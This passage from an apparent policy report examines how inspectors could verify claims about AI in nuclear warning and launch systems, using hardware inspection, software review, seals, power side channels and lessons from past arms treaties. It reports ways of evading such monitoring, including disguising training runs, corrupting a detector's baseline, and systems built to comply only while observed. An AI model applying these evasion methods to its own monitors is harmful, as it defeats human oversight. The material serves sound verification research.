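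Inspectors could examine the chip itself. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes the usual procedure. Technicians remove the chip's packaging, polish or etch away its layers one by one, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with those of a trusted "golden chip". *EVHA* (2022) proposes automating the comparison with software that looks for added, deleted or changed circuit cells.

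Such images could expose an undeclared neural processor inside an ordinary-looking chip. They would also show inspectors the chip's whole design. The method destroys the chip, so inspectors would have to pick a few at random and assume that the others were the same. They would also need good reason to trust the golden chip. Even a perfect match would not show what software the chip runs.

Tracing connections is cruder but often more informative. Inspectors would start with a wiring diagram, follow each cable to its far end, and send a test signal through it to see where the signal arrives. They would also search for radio parts and measure any transmissions. This would produce a map of which machines can send data to which others. The map would also be useful to an enemy, because it would show which cables to cut.

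Inspectors who looked only for a cable between a warning computer and a launch computer could miss an indirect route. If both computers connected to the same maintenance network, data might still pass from one to the other. Technicians can also carry data between unconnected computers on a memory stick. Inspectors would therefore also have to trace the connections of the machines linked to each computer, and ask how staff install updates.

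### Reading the software

A software inventory lists every program, library and data file on a system, with version numbers. Inspectors would compare the owner's list with their own scan of the storage. They should use their own equipment, because an altered operating system could hide files from a scan. A matching list would show that the declared files were present and the scan found no others. However, a neural network can be stored under a harmless file name, and disk drives and network cards often have small processors whose software an ordinary scan does not reach. A rival could also use the list to work out which known security flaws the system might have.

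Source code, the version that programmers write and read, would tell inspectors much more. They could follow each calculation from the radar data to the screen and ask about any large table of numbers. But a country could show inspectors one program and install another. With a reproducible build, two teams that start from the same source code, compiler and settings produce bit-for-bit identical files. If inspectors built the program themselves and their file matched the one installed in the warning centre, they would know that the installed file came from the code they had reviewed.

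Old military software may be hard to rebuild, because some compilers insert the date into each file and others no longer run on any available machine. A compromised compiler could also add instructions missing from the source, and if both teams used it, they would get the same bad file. Rebuilding the software with an independent compiler would reduce this risk. Reproducible builds also cannot show where a table of numbers came from. If the table holds a neural network's weights, the build will copy them unchanged.

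If the state withheld its source code, inspectors could analyse the finished program. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and Wang, 2022) presents BTD, a tool that recovers neural networks from programs for common desktop and server processors. It recovers each network's operations, structure and weights in enough detail to rebuild a program that behaves identically. *NeuroDeX* (2025) extends the approach to more types of processor. Its tests covered 96 programs made from 12 common networks, and eight more whose weights used lower-precision numbers. For those eight, it recovered models that behaved similarly to the originals.

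Recovering a working network from a supposedly AI-free program would nearly prove a violation, but failing to recover one would be much weaker evidence of compliance. These tools take programs that are known to contain a network and were built with standard AI compilers, so their success rates do not show how often they would find a hand-coded network inside a large radar system. Liu and colleagues also show that a recovered model helps an attacker construct inputs that fool it, so an inspector who extracted a permitted missile classifier could learn how to get a missile past it.

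### Evidence between visits

The CSET design uses a cryptographic hash as the fingerprint. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The chance that two different files share a hash by accident is roughly 1 in 10^77, and nobody has a practical way to recover a file from its hash. Inspectors could therefore keep a record of secret code by storing only its hash.

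At the next visit, inspectors would hash the installed files and compare the results with the earlier hashes. A mismatch would show that something had changed but not what, so inspectors could not tell a security repair from a new neural network. The comparison is also unreliable if the inspected computer calculates its own hash, because altered software could return the old answer. Hashes can also reveal a little information. A rival that owned a copy of a commercial program could check whether its hash matched, and so learn that the warning centre used that version.

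AI has raised new doubts about cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. They did not name the methods, but said that the US government's new post-quantum standards were unaffected. One of those standards builds digital signatures entirely from hash functions and can use SHA-256, so SHA-256 is probably still safe. Some signature schemes may be less secure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI model helped weaken HAWK, a signature scheme that no production system yet relied on. A treaty meant to last decades would need a way to replace its cryptographic methods.

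Signatures matter for start-up records, which show what software a computer loaded when someone switched it on. Each program hashes the next one before running it, and a security chip combines the hashes into a running value, where H is the hash function:

new value = H(old value, hash of the next program)

Changing any program, or the order of the programs, changes the final value. The inspectors send the chip a new random number, and the chip signs it together with the value so that the owner cannot reuse an old answer. The inspectors then compare the value with the one the approved software would produce. They do not need to see the software, but they may learn when the computer last restarted.

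A start-up record does not cover programs loaded later, and a warning computer may run for months without restarting. Inspectors must also be sure which machine the security chip belongs to, because a compliant computer in the next room could supply the record instead. Choosing the chip's manufacturer would also be difficult, because few states would trust a chip made by their rival, whether it was installed in the rival's computer or their own.

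Tamper-evident seals are much simpler. Inspectors close a cabinet with a seal that has a unique pattern, photograph the pattern and check it against the photograph at the next visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals on nuclear material and on its own monitoring equipment. A seal reveals almost nothing about a cabinet's contents, and inspectors can seal an unused connector as easily as a door. But a skilled opponent may be able to copy a seal or open it without leaving a mark, and a seal does not protect against an update that arrives through a permitted cable. Seals and hashes therefore work better together, since a seal can reveal a replaced part and a hash can reveal a replaced file.

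### Power and emissions

The electric current a computer draws varies with the work it is doing, and its circuits give off faint radio signals. Inspectors could record both while a machine ran its approved software, then leave a sensor to flag anything that differed from the recording.

Mittelsteadt based the emission sensor on *IDEA* (Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, 2019), a method that compares a device's radio signals with those of a clean reference device. Mittelsteadt reports that IDEA detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. In a related test, Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2019) monitored a medical system built on two small single-board computers and detected every attack that diverted a program from its normal sequence of steps. Other researchers have used emissions to detect small program changes on a Siemens industrial controller. These devices are roughly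 comparable to the simple electronics inside a weapon, but none was military, and the researchers were checking for altered programs, not neural networks.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, a processor for large data centres. They made 930 five-second recordings, using 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier sorted the recordings into AI training, AI models in use and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

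Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by between 28 and 69 per cent. After they prepared the classifier with examples of the other disguises, it detected three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. Its detection rate for the hardest was lower and much less certain, with a 95 per cent interval of 48 to 88 per cent. Detection rose to at least 98 per cent when they added a rule based on the brief dip in power as a model updates its weights. This rule would not help detect a finished missile classifier, which does not update its weights in service.

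The closest test of Mittelsteadt's monitoring idea is *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), which also used a single H200. Kimpson recorded the processor idling and running a language model, then set a detector to flag anything else. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training. In a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 training sessions hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That rate would mean about 1,000 false alarms a year, but one alarm is too few to establish a rate.

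The detector's accuracy in the experiment also depended on the first recording. When Kimpson left idle periods out of it, the detector signalled an alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the processor was idle. A nuclear warning system could have the same problem, because a recording made in peacetime would not include the workload of a real crisis. The monitor might then signal a violation just when both governments were most nervous. When the recording covered only a few minutes on a single day, the detector also wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days.

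The detector can fail without warning if the operator corrupts the recording of permitted work used to set its alarm threshold. Kimpson set the threshold using 340 short periods of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 periods of training, the detector completely missed the best-hidden training run and still gave no alarm on permitted work. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the original recording. They should also test the alarm from time to time by running forbidden work. Some of these tests should be hard to detect, because the corrupted detector still caught more than 99 per cent of undisguised training.

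An alarm from Kimpson's detector indicates only that the processor is doing undeclared work, since the alarm was also on almost constantly during undeclared work unrelated to AI. That might be acceptable on a computer with one fixed job, where any new program should be explained, but the detector would be useless on an office machine.

The conditions in these tests were far from those in a weapon. Gargiulo and Kulp's models had between 4 billion and 21 billion weights, and Kimpson's had 168 million, while the missile-track classifier described earlier had one million. At about two operations per weight, a processor doing ten billion operations a second would classify a radar track in 0.2 milliseconds. If the classifier handled one track a second, it would be active for 0.02 per cent of the time, amid much ordinary signal processing. Nobody has published a detection rate for that case. Command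 equipment also often has metal shielding to keep spies from picking up its signals, so a radio sensor would have to go inside the shield.

States would have good reason to keep out a sensor that could recognise a hidden model, because it might also reveal what a radar had detected. In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) used measurements such as power consumption and emissions to work out a network's layers, neurons and weights. Once they knew the structure, they could recover the network's input data from a single measurement. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) describes an attack that identified the structure of well-known image networks with about 90 per cent accuracy, using only power readings available to ordinary software.

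### Inspecting a warning computer

Suppose a state declares that a computer in its warning centre has no learned component and no electronic path to launch authority. The computer fills one locked cabinet. Two cables bring in radar data, a third runs to a screen, and a fourth connector is for maintenance. An officer who sees an attack on the screen reports it on a separate telephone.

To test the claim about launch, inspectors would trace all four connections, look for others and check the cabinet for radio parts. They would find out where the maintenance equipment had been and what else it connected to. They would then search again from the launch console, in case they had missed a path. If neither search found a path between the cabinet and the console, and nobody carried data between the systems, the claim would be true on the day of the visit. Seals on the cabinet and the unused connectors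 would provide some evidence of whether it stayed true over the following months.

The claim about learned components would take far more work. Inspectors would review the source code, rebuild the program and compare it with the installed files. They would ask for the origin of every large table, scan the storage for anything undeclared and examine the small processors on the boards. A power sensor might then detect later changes. Each method tests a different part of the declaration:

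| Method | Evidence about a learned component | Evidence about a path to launch | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board and chip inspection | Undeclared processors | Radio parts and extra connectors | A permitted processor can run a small model |
| Tracing connections | Whether another computer processes the data first | Direct and indirect links | Someone could add a link later |
| Inventory and source review | Unexplained programs and tables | Software that sends data to other systems | A learned table may look like an engineer's |
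| Reproducible build and hashes | Whether the reviewed code is the installed code | Little | The files could change after the check |
| Binary analysis | Networks in programs without source code | Some evidence of outgoing messages | The tools may not recognise an unusual network |
| Signed start-up record | Whether the approved software loaded | None | The computer could load something else later |
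| Seals | Whether someone opened the cabinet | Whether someone used a sealed connector | A good forgery, or an update through a permitted cable |
| Power measurement | Departures from the original recording | None | A small model may be too faint, or part of the recording |

Even if none of the checks found a violation, AI could still affect the warning. A neural network at the radar site might filter the echoes before they reached this computer, and the declaration about the computer would still be accurate. Inspectors would also have to visit the radar, or the state would have to declare what processes the data before it reaches the computer.

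The physical firebreak is easier to check because inspectors can examine a boundary without understanding everything inside it. This cabinet has four connectors to inspect, but a one-terabyte disk inside it could hold 250,000 files the size of a four-megabyte classifier, and a neural network could be part of a larger file. Adding a cable requires a person with tools and leaves evidence for the next inspector, while someone can change software through a permitted connection. The two governments would not need to agree on a definition of AI, because a missing cable blocks both neural networks and hand-written programs.

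A one-way link would be almost as easy to check. If a launch system had to send out maintenance readings, its designers could put a light source on the inside and only a light detector on the outside, so that nothing could travel back. Inspectors would need to examine those two parts and look for any other connection. A checkpoint program that blocks certain messages would be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to trust its code and the computer running it.

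The physical separation that Kimball proposes could therefore be checked fairly well. But the officer might still see a false attack on the screen and pick up the telephone, so a state worried about false warnings would need some assurance about the software too.

### Monitoring large data centres

The data centres that train the most capable general models are easier to monitor than weapons. Daley notes that a large training run is fairly visible because it needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and coordination between many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six layers of checks for this kind of work. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would combine cameras, inspectors and controls built into chips. Inspectors would also rerun declared work to check that it matched the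 declaration. If these methods could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) claimed that data-centre inspectors would find no physical traces distinguishing permitted from forbidden computation. The measurements on the H200 have since weakened that claim for training, at least on that processor.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a power meter on a whole facility could detect AI training. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls regularly. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations,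 but a full day of monitoring detected at least 87 per cent of the runs that used it. In small experiments, this disguise increased the computation needed for training by 93 to 267 per cent. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much hidden computation is possible for a given record of power use.

None of this would find a small model inside a weapon. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each example, so a classifier with one million weights and 100 million simulated radar tracks would need about 6 × 10^14 operations. A laptop doing 100 billion operations a second could finish in under two hours, in any office. If a treaty covered training runs above 10^25 operations, this run would fall below the threshold by a factor of about 17 billion.

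Data-centre monitoring would be more relevant if a headquarters relied on a large language model, or if a warning centre sent its radar data to a data centre for analysis. A meter might then show what kind of work the chips were doing, though not for whom. Rerunning declared work would also be useful for inspecting a weapon. Hand-written rules always produce the same output from the same input, so inspectors could feed recorded radar data to both an approved copy and the computer in service, and compare the results. Any difference would need an explanation, but a hidden model that acted only in rare conditions could still pass the test.

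## Giving inspectors access without exposing secrets

An inspector who confirms that a launch computer contains no neural network also learns a lot about how to attack it. The wiring map, the list of programs and the power readings would all be useful to the cyber forces of the inspector's country. Some writers call this the transparency paradox. States want openness before they will trust an agreement, but openness can make them easier to attack than they would be with no agreement.

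Daley takes the underlying argument from political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. An agreement can work only if one state will risk giving as much access as the other needs to be satisfied. For AI in nuclear command, the access needed may be far more than states will risk.

### Why command systems are harder to open than silos

A missile silo is fairly easy to show a rival. Satellites have photographed silos for decades, and an inspector's count of the warheads on the missile inside does not help anyone destroy the silo.

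A flaw in command software is especially valuable to an enemy because a state may run the same program on every launch console it owns, so one flaw could disable all of them at once. The enemy can keep the flaw secret for years, and the owner might not find out until an order failed to arrive. Inspectors might also learn how a system evaluates evidence. If a warning program ignores objects below a certain speed, a rival that knew the speed could design a weapon to stay under it.

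Modernisation is making the problem worse. Hays expects the American move from analogue to digital equipment to improve speed and resilience but also to create unprecedented vulnerabilities. Kimball warns that the Pentagon plans to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems. Inspectors verifying a nuclear promise could then also see networks that the United States would use in a conventional war, possibly against the inspectors' own country.

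Better monitoring does not necessarily help. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which revives the fear of spying. AI makes this worse because it can extract more information from the same records. A state that hands over harmless-looking maintenance logs today has to consider what a rival might infer from them with the software available in ten years.

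### How earlier treaties protected secrets

From 1988, under the INF Treaty, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and watched what came out of its gate day and night. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Utah. The Americans had to make sure that no banned SS-20 missiles left the plant among the permitted SS-25s. They had no right to enter the workshops, but they could check any vehicle big enough to carry an SS-20, X-ray part of a missile inside its canister, and look inside up to eight canisters a year.

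Each side could also inspect declared sites at short notice, 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 times a year for the next five and 10 times a year for the last five, 185 in all. A government could object to individual inspectors on the other's list, but it could not refuse a properly requested inspection. The two sides still had disputes. In March 1990 the Soviets sent some missiles out of Votkinsk without having them X-rayed, because the two sides had not agreed how to operate the machine.

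Watching the gate could also work for software, but it would be easier to evade. A state could promise to send every update to its launch system through one declared computer, where inspectors would record each file's fingerprint without reading the file. The inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too short to hold a missile stage, but a neural network can be small enough for someone to carry past the declared computer on a memory stick.

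New START relied on declarations and spot checks. Twice a year the two sides exchanged data on their missiles, bombers and bases, and they sent each other more than 25,000 notifications of movements and other changes. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. Inspectors named the site only after landing in the country. At a missile base they chose one missile, and the hosts opened its nose and covered the warheads so the inspectors could count them without seeing their shape. If the hosts said a covered object was not a warhead, inspectors could check it with a neutron detector.

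The two countries carried out 328 of these inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020, and they never resumed. In August 2022 Russia invoked a clause that let a party exempt sites temporarily in exceptional cases, and applied it to every site it had. Six months later it suspended its participation in the treaty. A treaty on AI would also need an exemption for emergencies, since no government would admit inspectors to a warning centre during an alert. But it should limit how many sites a state can exempt at once and for how long.

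Letting inspectors choose a site at the last moment would also work well for software. The serial numbers that New START required on every missile would work too, at least for hardware. Covers would not, because inspectors can count warheads under covers but can't tell what a covered computer is running.

Albertson (2026) proposes in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* that the next treaty between the United States and Russia focus on inspections and information sharing instead of numerical limits. This approach could suit AI because two governments could start declaring and showing some of their systems before agreeing on what to forbid.

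As Panda and McKeon explain, the IAEA checks civilian programmes inside states, whereas under INF and New START each rival sent its own inspectors to examine the other. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT can keep their military sites entirely out of the IAEA's reach, so its record does not show that they would open a command post to an international body.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's methods are still instructive. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal it and film it, making about 3,000 field visits a year worldwide. They check whether a significant quantity has gone missing, which for plutonium is eight kilograms. States may reject individual inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran used this right to bar several of the most experienced. In 1993 North Korea refused the agency's request for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites,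 and the agency could only report the refusal to the Security Council.

Early nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared sites and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. In response, governments created the Additional Protocol, which is now in force in more than 140 states. It gives inspectors access to more places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. A state can ask to limit what inspectors see, for example to protect commercial secrets, but this "managed access" must not stop them from resolving the question they are investigating.

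Inspectors can't account for software by weight, as they do for nuclear material, because copying a model takes nothing away from the original. The IAEA's practice of comparing many sources would transfer better. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviews 24 of the agency's tools and credits the agency's success to comparing states' reports with its own inspections and with outside information. The agency adds new material to its database of public sources twice a day. Analysts could similarly compare a state's declaration about its warning software with military contracts, job advertisements and engineers' publications, though this would work much better for the United States than for North Korea.

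Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems of each type, including the Additional Protocol, INF and New START. But those systems faced only a few known attempts at serious violations. INF inspections also ended in 2001, before Russia tested the missile that led to the treaty's collapse, so American intelligence agencies caught that violation without inspectors. An AI treaty could not count on the same help, because a small file is harder for intelligence agencies to detect than a missile test.

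### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical weapons inspectors come closest to having a right to go anywhere. Before the pandemic, they made about 240 routine visits a year to chemical plants. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope.

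The accused state can protect its secrets through managed access. It may remove papers, cover equipment, restrict chemical tests to the presence or absence of listed substances, or let inspectors choose a sample of rooms instead of seeing them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way.

The convention also expressly permits covering computers and logging them off. That is sensible when inspectors are checking a building for nerve gas. But in an AI inspection the computer is the evidence, so drafters could not copy this part of the convention and would have to invent rules for inspecting a machine without reading everything on it.

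The timetable would not suit AI either. The state gets at least 12 hours' warning before inspectors arrive in the country and can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the perimeter, which makes five days in all. Inspectors can watch the exits while they wait, which helps if someone tries to remove drums of chemicals by lorry, but not if someone deletes a four-megabyte network, which takes less than a second. A treaty on AI might therefore require the state to preserve the machine's contents at once, for example by sealing its storage drive in front of a resident inspector, and negotiate access later.

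Under managed access, the crew of a launch control centre might pass its duties to another centre, remove codes and documents, and cover the displays. Inspectors would then pick one console. A local technician would take out its storage drive and connect it to a reader that both governments have examined, typing only the commands the inspectors request. The reader would show whether each file matches the approved version. If one does not, the inspectors could ask what it is, and a procedure agreed beforehand would determine how much more they can see.

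This would protect most secrets but take the centre out of service for some hours. A state with dozens of launch centres could manage without one for that long, but a state with a single national warning centre probably could not, and would have to offer a backup machine instead. Inspecting the backup would reveal nothing about the machine in use unless inspectors could choose which of the two to examine.

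### What an information barrier hides

Nuclear scientists have worked for decades on the similar problem of confirming that an object is a warhead without learning how its owner built it. Detectors can identify uranium and plutonium by the energies of their gamma rays. In July 1989, American scientists placed a detector on a missile launcher aboard the Soviet cruiser Slava, in the Black Sea, and picked up uranium-235 and plutonium-239 from the warhead inside. This confirmed that the warhead was there, but such readings can also give clues to a warhead's design.

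An information barrier keeps the readings inside a closed box. The box might check whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more than an agreed amount, perhaps 500 grams. The inspector sees only a green light, which comes on if the object passes every check.

Both sides have to trust the box. The owner fears that it will store or transmit the readings, while the inspector fears that it will show green for anything the owner puts in front of it. The inspector would most like to take the box apart after a measurement, but by then it has handled secrets and the owner will not want to let it leave. One way around this is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector pick one to use and another to take home unused and dismantle. The inspector can also test the chosen box on known materials before and after the visit.

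An information barrier is easier to trust when its electronics are simple. Princeton researchers built one around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that powered the Apple II home computer. It has only a few thousand transistors, few enough to examine under a microscope, and it is unlikely that anyone in 1975 tampered with it to deceive future arms inspectors.

Another Princeton experiment, published in 2016, was designed to show that two objects were identical without revealing anything else about them. The researchers fired neutrons through arrangements of small metal cubes at detectors without electronics, in which each recorded neutron leaves a visible bubble.

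The method depends on loading the detectors in advance. Suppose the genuine object lets 700 neutrons through to one detector. The owner secretly preloads that detector with 300 bubbles, and each of the others with however many it needs for a genuine object to bring its total to about 1,000. If the object is genuine, the inspector sees roughly 1,000 everywhere and learns nothing about its shape. A fake that let only 550 neutrons through would bring that detector's total to 850. Chance variation in a count of 1,000 is about √1,000, or 32, so a shortfall of 150 would stand out.

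A dishonest owner might preload the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner has to prepare two sets, and the inspector chooses at random which to use on a trusted reference object and which on the object under test. An owner who had doctored one set would have an even chance of being caught in each round, and less than one chance in 1,000 of getting through ten rounds undetected.

In the experiment, matching arrangements of cubes produced only the expected random scatter, and the detectors picked up the difference when arrangements did not match. The test was done in a laboratory on harmless metal, and it did not settle where a trusted reference warhead would come from.

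### A code-checking device

Software should be easier to verify than warheads in one respect, because two copies of a program are identical to the last bit. A device could fingerprint the files on a launch computer, compare the results with approved fingerprints stored in the device, and show a green light if they match or a red light if they don't. Inspectors would not see the code or even the fingerprints.

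But a match shows only that the installed program is the approved one. If inspectors took their reference copy from a randomly chosen console in service, and every console contained the same banned network, every comparison would pass. Someone from outside the owner's government would have to examine the code thoroughly at least once. A code-checking box could therefore move the intrusive work to a single review before certification, and later visits would reveal very little. That would be an improvement, because one review in a guarded room is easier to control than dozens of visits to command posts.

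Searching unfamiliar code for a neural network behind a barrier is much less promising. Plutonium has physical properties that both sides can agree to measure, while a table of numbers produced by training may look exactly like one an engineer wrote. A red light would also be hard to resolve, because the inspectors would not know what had set it off, and the owner could not prove the alarm false without revealing the code the barrier was meant to protect.

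The electronics would need to be more complicated too. If a 6502 ran a million steps a second and needed 1,000 steps to fingerprint each byte, it would take a little over an hour to process a four-megabyte file and about 32 years to process a one-terabyte disk. A modern processor could process the disk in an afternoon, but nobody can inspect its billions of transistors in the same way. Old chips might suit a launch console with small, fixed programs, but they would be useless for a data centre.

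Similar checking programs exist. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected a piece of code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. According to the article, code has an advantage over human inspectors because its designers can ensure that it retains only what the job requires. That holds only if the computer running the code can also be trusted. The three organisations were cooperating, but a nuclear state would have to assume that its rival had tampered with the machine.

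Even yes-or-no answers can reveal secrets. Twenty of them are enough to pick out one possibility among 1,048,576. An inspector who could choose the questions freely might therefore work out a secret number, such as the speed below which a warning program ignores an object. The treaty would have to set the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors could ask them.

Daley proposes that any monitoring system should have "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can check for itself what a device collected, kept and passed on, without relying on the inspectors' promise to ignore information unrelated to compliance. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of secret information in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley does not think this shows that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile government.

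### A ladder of access

States can start with confidence-building measures instead of inspections. These measures, such as talks and exchanges of information, make accidental war less likely but don't prove that anyone is complying. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* traces them to the Cold War and suggests that the United States and China might both be interested in an agreement on human involvement in early warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), a study sponsored by the State Department, proposes such measures for nuclear command.

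*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) stresses that verification tools differ in strength, and tries to measure how intensive past regimes were. The forms of access below are ordered roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Form of access | What other states learn | What the state risks | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | Which decisions people are supposed to make | Very little | Whether equipment and crews follow the doctrine |
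| Confidential declarations | Which systems contain AI, and for what purpose | A leaked list would help hackers choose targets | Whether the list is correct and complete |
| Exchanges between verification experts | How the other side defines AI and which tests it trusts | Experts may reveal gaps in their own methods | Every claim about a real system |
| Reports to a standing expert group | Changes from year to year, and contradictions | A long record that rivals can combine with other intelligence | Whether the reports match the equipment |
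| Demonstrations on surrogate systems | How often a method finds hidden AI, and what it leaks | Design habits, and ways to beat the test | Whether the real system resembles the surrogate |
| Random visits | Whether a chosen machine matches its declaration that day | Layout, suppliers and possible routes for an attack | Undeclared sites and later changes |
| Challenge inspections | Whether there is evidence for a particular suspicion | Unrelated secrets, and demands made in bad faith | Whether someone removed the evidence first |

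Governments can publish doctrine without exposing many secrets because they choose the wording. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes a Chinese white paper of November 2025, which calls for humans to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapon systems to be under human control. Britain promised in 2022 to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. A rival cannot learn from either statement whether an officer can check a machine's warning before passing it on. More specific doctrine could make this clear, for instance by stating how many independent sensors must agree.

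Krawec suggests that AI companies might send confidential lists of their data-centre hardware to a verification body, as states do when they declare nuclear material. Krawec thinks this would be hard to achieve soon because no such body exists. Two governments could instead exchange lists directly, as the United States and Russia did under New START.

States could also reveal a list of their systems in stages. A state would write an entry for each system, add a long random number so that nobody could guess the contents, and hand over only a cryptographic fingerprint of the result. If a rival later had questions about one system, the state would reveal that entry and its random number, and the rival could check them against the fingerprint to confirm that the entry had not been changed. Researchers have proposed this for lists of warheads. The method keeps a state from secretly altering its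 declaration, but it cannot detect a system the state left out.

In September 2026 Panda and McKeon proposed an "expert verification exchange". They urged their readers, who work on AI verification, to talk more with people who have nuclear experience, and urged both groups to prepare the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. Such an exchange could begin without any government giving up a secret. If Russian and American specialists later joined one, they might start by classifying a hundred sample programs as automation or AI, and then discuss the ones they disagreed about. That would test Russia's complaint that there is no common definition to base commitments on.

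The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system of the nuclear test ban treaty. Daley cites it as evidence that shared testing can come before political agreement, but thinks AI needs much shorter cycles. The standing expert group that Kimball wants could do this kind of work for AI if governments gave it test systems as well as reports.

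In the summer of 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union went further, each letting the other's scientists bring their own equipment to its nuclear test site and measure an explosion there. Since 1974, disagreement over how to measure such explosions had helped keep a treaty limiting their size from coming into force. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990 and ratified the treaty that year. Both the experiment and warmer relations under Gorbachev helped make this possible.

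For AI, it would be safer to start with a mock warning computer that contains no real secrets. British and Norwegian specialists took a similar approach in 2009, when they rehearsed dismantling a warhead in Norway, using a radioactive cobalt source in place of the weapon. The Norwegians played the nuclear power and the British the inspectors. In an AI version, one team would build 20 mock computers and hide a small network in some of them. A second team would inspect them under managed access. A third would receive everything the inspectors had learned and try to work out the computers' weaknesses. The exercise would give governments a detection rate and a measure of what leaked, neither of which they have now.

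Some of the mock computers would have to be designed to comply only while being observed. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) compares such systems to malware that stays inactive when it detects a test environment. A state could also demonstrate a compliant surrogate and install a different system in its command posts, so demonstrations cannot replace visits.

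Baker's history suggests starting with limited visits and expanding them later. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, and each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed a weaker one. For AI, inspectors might first visit a retired launch console or a training centre, then a few consoles in service, and only much later a warning centre. The drawback is that the most worrying uses of AI, those in warning, would be inspected last.

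Challenge inspections would be the hardest to accept and also the hardest to interpret, because an honest state might refuse one to protect its secrets. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a state is cheating. Cheats would refuse an inspection 90 per cent of the time, and honest states 60 per cent of the time. After a refusal the chance that the state is cheating is:

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14 per cent

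Its rivals have learned almost nothing from the refusal. If good managed access meant that honest states refused only 5 per cent of the time, the same refusal would raise the estimated chance that the state was cheating to about 67 per cent. Protecting honest states' secrets therefore also deprives a cheating state of its best excuse for refusing. The treaty would still have to set out the consequences of a refusal. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection, so the convention provides no experience to draw on.
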